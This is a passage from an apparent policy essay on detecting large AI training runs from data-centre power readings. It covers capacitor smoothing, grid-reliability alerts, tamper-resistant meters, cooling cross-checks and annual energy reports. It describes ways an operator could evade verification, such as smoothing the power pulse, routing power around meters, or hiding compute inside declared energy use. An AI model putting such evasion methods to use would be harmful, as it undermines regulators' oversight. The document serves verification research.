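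Energy storage is easier for a verifier to deal with. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes racks whose power supplies contain capacitors that charge while the chips wait and discharge while they compute. In a test during language model training, the new supplies cut the rack's peak demand by 30% and largely removed the rapid variations in the power it drew from outside.

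The pulse remains between the capacitors and the chips, so a meter inside the rack could record it. Kimpson and colleagues say a meter on the storage would also work, since the storage has to charge and discharge in the same rhythm. But this would take many more meters, because at 36 chips per rack, Meta's cluster has about 2,300 racks of AI chips.

The capacitors also hold only 65 joules per chip, enough to supply 650 watts for a tenth of a second or 65 watts for a full second. Larger and slower swings would need more storage. Jensen and colleagues have built a rack-level prototype that combines filters with a larger energy store and needs no change to the training software.

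Training can still be detected after some kinds of power smoothing. Nvidia's GB200 chips have a setting that keeps their power from falling below a chosen level, but that level can be at most 90% of the chip's rated power, and short peaks can exceed the rating by at least 10%. According to Choukse and colleagues, this setting alone therefore could not keep a 100-megawatt job within a utility's 10-megawatt limit on rapid swings. Kimpson and colleagues found that removing half of the signal around the training rhythm lowered detection by at most two percentage points. Removing at least 90% near the middle of the search range reduced detection to 45–63%.

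Smoothing is likely to become more common. On 4 May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert about data centres and other large computing loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says NERC had observed oscillations within seconds, too fast for grid operators to respond. The alert recommends seven actions to grid companies, but Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that these are not mandatory. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that NERC planned to write binding standards by the end of 2026, which could take effect in 2027 if the federal energy regulator approves them.

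The same worries about the grid are also a reason to install better instruments. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* lists high-resolution fault recording among the seven actions. Fault recorders normally keep only the moments around a disturbance, so they would have to record continuously to detect training. Choukse and colleagues recommend a system that constantly analyses the frequencies in a data centre's power and reacts to dangerous ones, which is closer to what a verifier needs. An operator might buy this system to protect the grid, and an AI regulator could then ask for the results.

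### Who could fit and protect the meters

Existing meters are often too slow. Meta takes readings from its most important power equipment every three seconds at best, whereas Kimpson and colleagues' method needs two readings a second. Ardestani and colleagues considered using Meta's readings to control their smoothing software but found them too infrequent.

Monitoring would require few new meters if they were high enough in the power supply. Meta's 150-megawatt site has five buildings, each with four halls, and each hall has three main switchboards rated at around 3 megawatts, so 60 meters could measure the whole site. Who installs the meters depends mostly on whom the verifier trusts.

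Makers of switchboards, backup power systems and rack power supplies already build sensors into them, so they could add more frequent readings and sign them with a key the operator cannot extract. They are also well placed to measure the power before any energy storage smooths it. For example, Nvidia designed the power supply for its GB300 racks with the Taiwanese company LITEON.

Schneider Electric, Vertiv and Eaton are among the leading suppliers of electrical equipment for data centres, but ABB, Siemens, Legrand, Delta and Huawei also sell it. The market is less concentrated than the one for disk drives, and its suppliers are spread across Europe, the United States and Asia, so buyers could easily avoid a duty that applied to only one or two of them.

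Supplier concentration matters less for metering than for refusing sales, because many firms can make a suitable meter. A government could require data-centre operators to have one and let any approved company supply it, much as US wiretap law puts the main duty on telephone companies. Power-equipment makers' records of orders, particularly for large transformers and backup systems, would still help to find sites.

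A utility already owns a sealed meter at the edge of the site, and its customers are used to leaving it alone. Billing meters are far too slow to detect training, but utilities also have instruments that take dozens of readings a second to watch for disturbances on the grid. Having the utility take the measurements is probably the simplest arrangement for a national regulator.

However, any equipment the operator installs to smooth its power is on the customer's side of the meter, so the utility measures only the smoothed load. The utility's readings also combine the power used by everything behind each connection, so a training run in one building could be hard to pick out on a busy campus. A data centre with its own gas turbines may take little or no power from the grid.

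Rival governments would be unlikely to accept readings from each other's utilities. Their inspectors would want to install their own meters, seal them and check that no cable bypassed them. Kimpson and colleagues assume an arrangement like this, in which the verifier owns the meter and the operator cannot tamper with it.

Cooling equipment could help a verifier detect power that bypasses the meters. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. In a water-cooled site, a verifier can calculate the heat from the flow of water and how much it warms up. About 24 litres of water a second, warming by 10°C, carries away 1 megawatt of heat. If the meters showed 20 megawatts of power and the water carried away 25 megawatts of heat, some of the power must have come through another cable.

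Makers such as Vertiv and Schneider Electric sell both power and cooling equipment, so rival governments would want to check the two measurements separately. The method would also be less accurate at an air-cooled site like Meta's. Cooling readings alone could not reveal training, because water and metal warm up too slowly to follow a pulse of about a second.

Operators have good reason to object to very fast meters. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover parts of a model and even users' text. A building meter that measures the combined power of thousands of chips a few times a second should reveal much less. A competitor could still use the raw readings to learn when a training run started, how fast its steps were and how often it failed, so the readings would need protection.

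### Why annual energy reports are not enough

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use to a European database each year. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The reports cover each site's total energy use and the part used by computing equipment, along with its water use, waste heat, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. The first reports were due in September 2024.

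The main federal surveys in the United States are less detailed. The Energy Information Administration collects monthly and annual data on electricity sales from utilities, grouped only into broad customer categories such as homes, businesses and industry. It also surveys a sample of commercial buildings every few years. These figures help estimate national demand, but they are not a register of data centres.

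The table compares how often different sources provide readings.

| Readings | How often | What they could show about training |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp's probe | 10 million times a second | The weight update on one chip |
| Building meter in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation | At least twice a second | The pulse of a whole cluster |
| Rahman and Tajdari's chip readings | Once a second | Training, when combined with temperature, memory use and other readings |
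| Meta's fastest building readings | Every 3 seconds | Checkpoint dips, but not a one-second pulse |
| Utilities' checks of planned against actual use | Every 5–15 minutes | Large changes in demand |
| EU data-centre reports | Once a year | Total energy use |

An annual total contains no pulses, and even a significant training run may hardly affect it. Take a run that just reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Assume that it uses H100s at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, or about 396 trillion operations a second, and that each chip needs 1 kilowatt including its share of the site's other equipment:

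- Chip-hours: 10^25 ÷ 396 trillion ÷ 3,600 = about 7 million
- Energy for the run: 7 million hours × 1 kilowatt = 7 gigawatt-hours
- Energy for a 100-megawatt site running all year: 100 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 876 gigawatt-hours

The run would account for about 0.8% of the site's annual energy use. A hot summer could easily change the total by as much.

More frequent totals would help only a little, because the energy needed for each calculation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing could fit within a site's measured energy use, even if the meter were perfect and the declared work had really run. From measurements on A100 chips, they put the upper limit at 116% of the machines' full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100%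 because chips do more operations a second in some formats than in others.

That limit assumes that several quantities take their worst values at once, which might not happen in one real job. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a case that hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity. With much stricter conditions, including re-running the declared work to measure its energy use, they reduced the upper limit to 5.9%. Under those conditions, an energy total could be a useful check on an operator's other records.

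Annual reports can also help an authority decide where to put faster meters. At 1 kilowatt per chip, the EU's 500-kilowatt threshold corresponds to about 500 H100s, so the database should include many sites too small to find reliably by satellite. NERC is also working on a register of large computing loads (NERC, 2026). Neither list would distinguish AI clusters from other data centres, but an authority could compare the listed sites with orders for AI chips, switches and power equipment.
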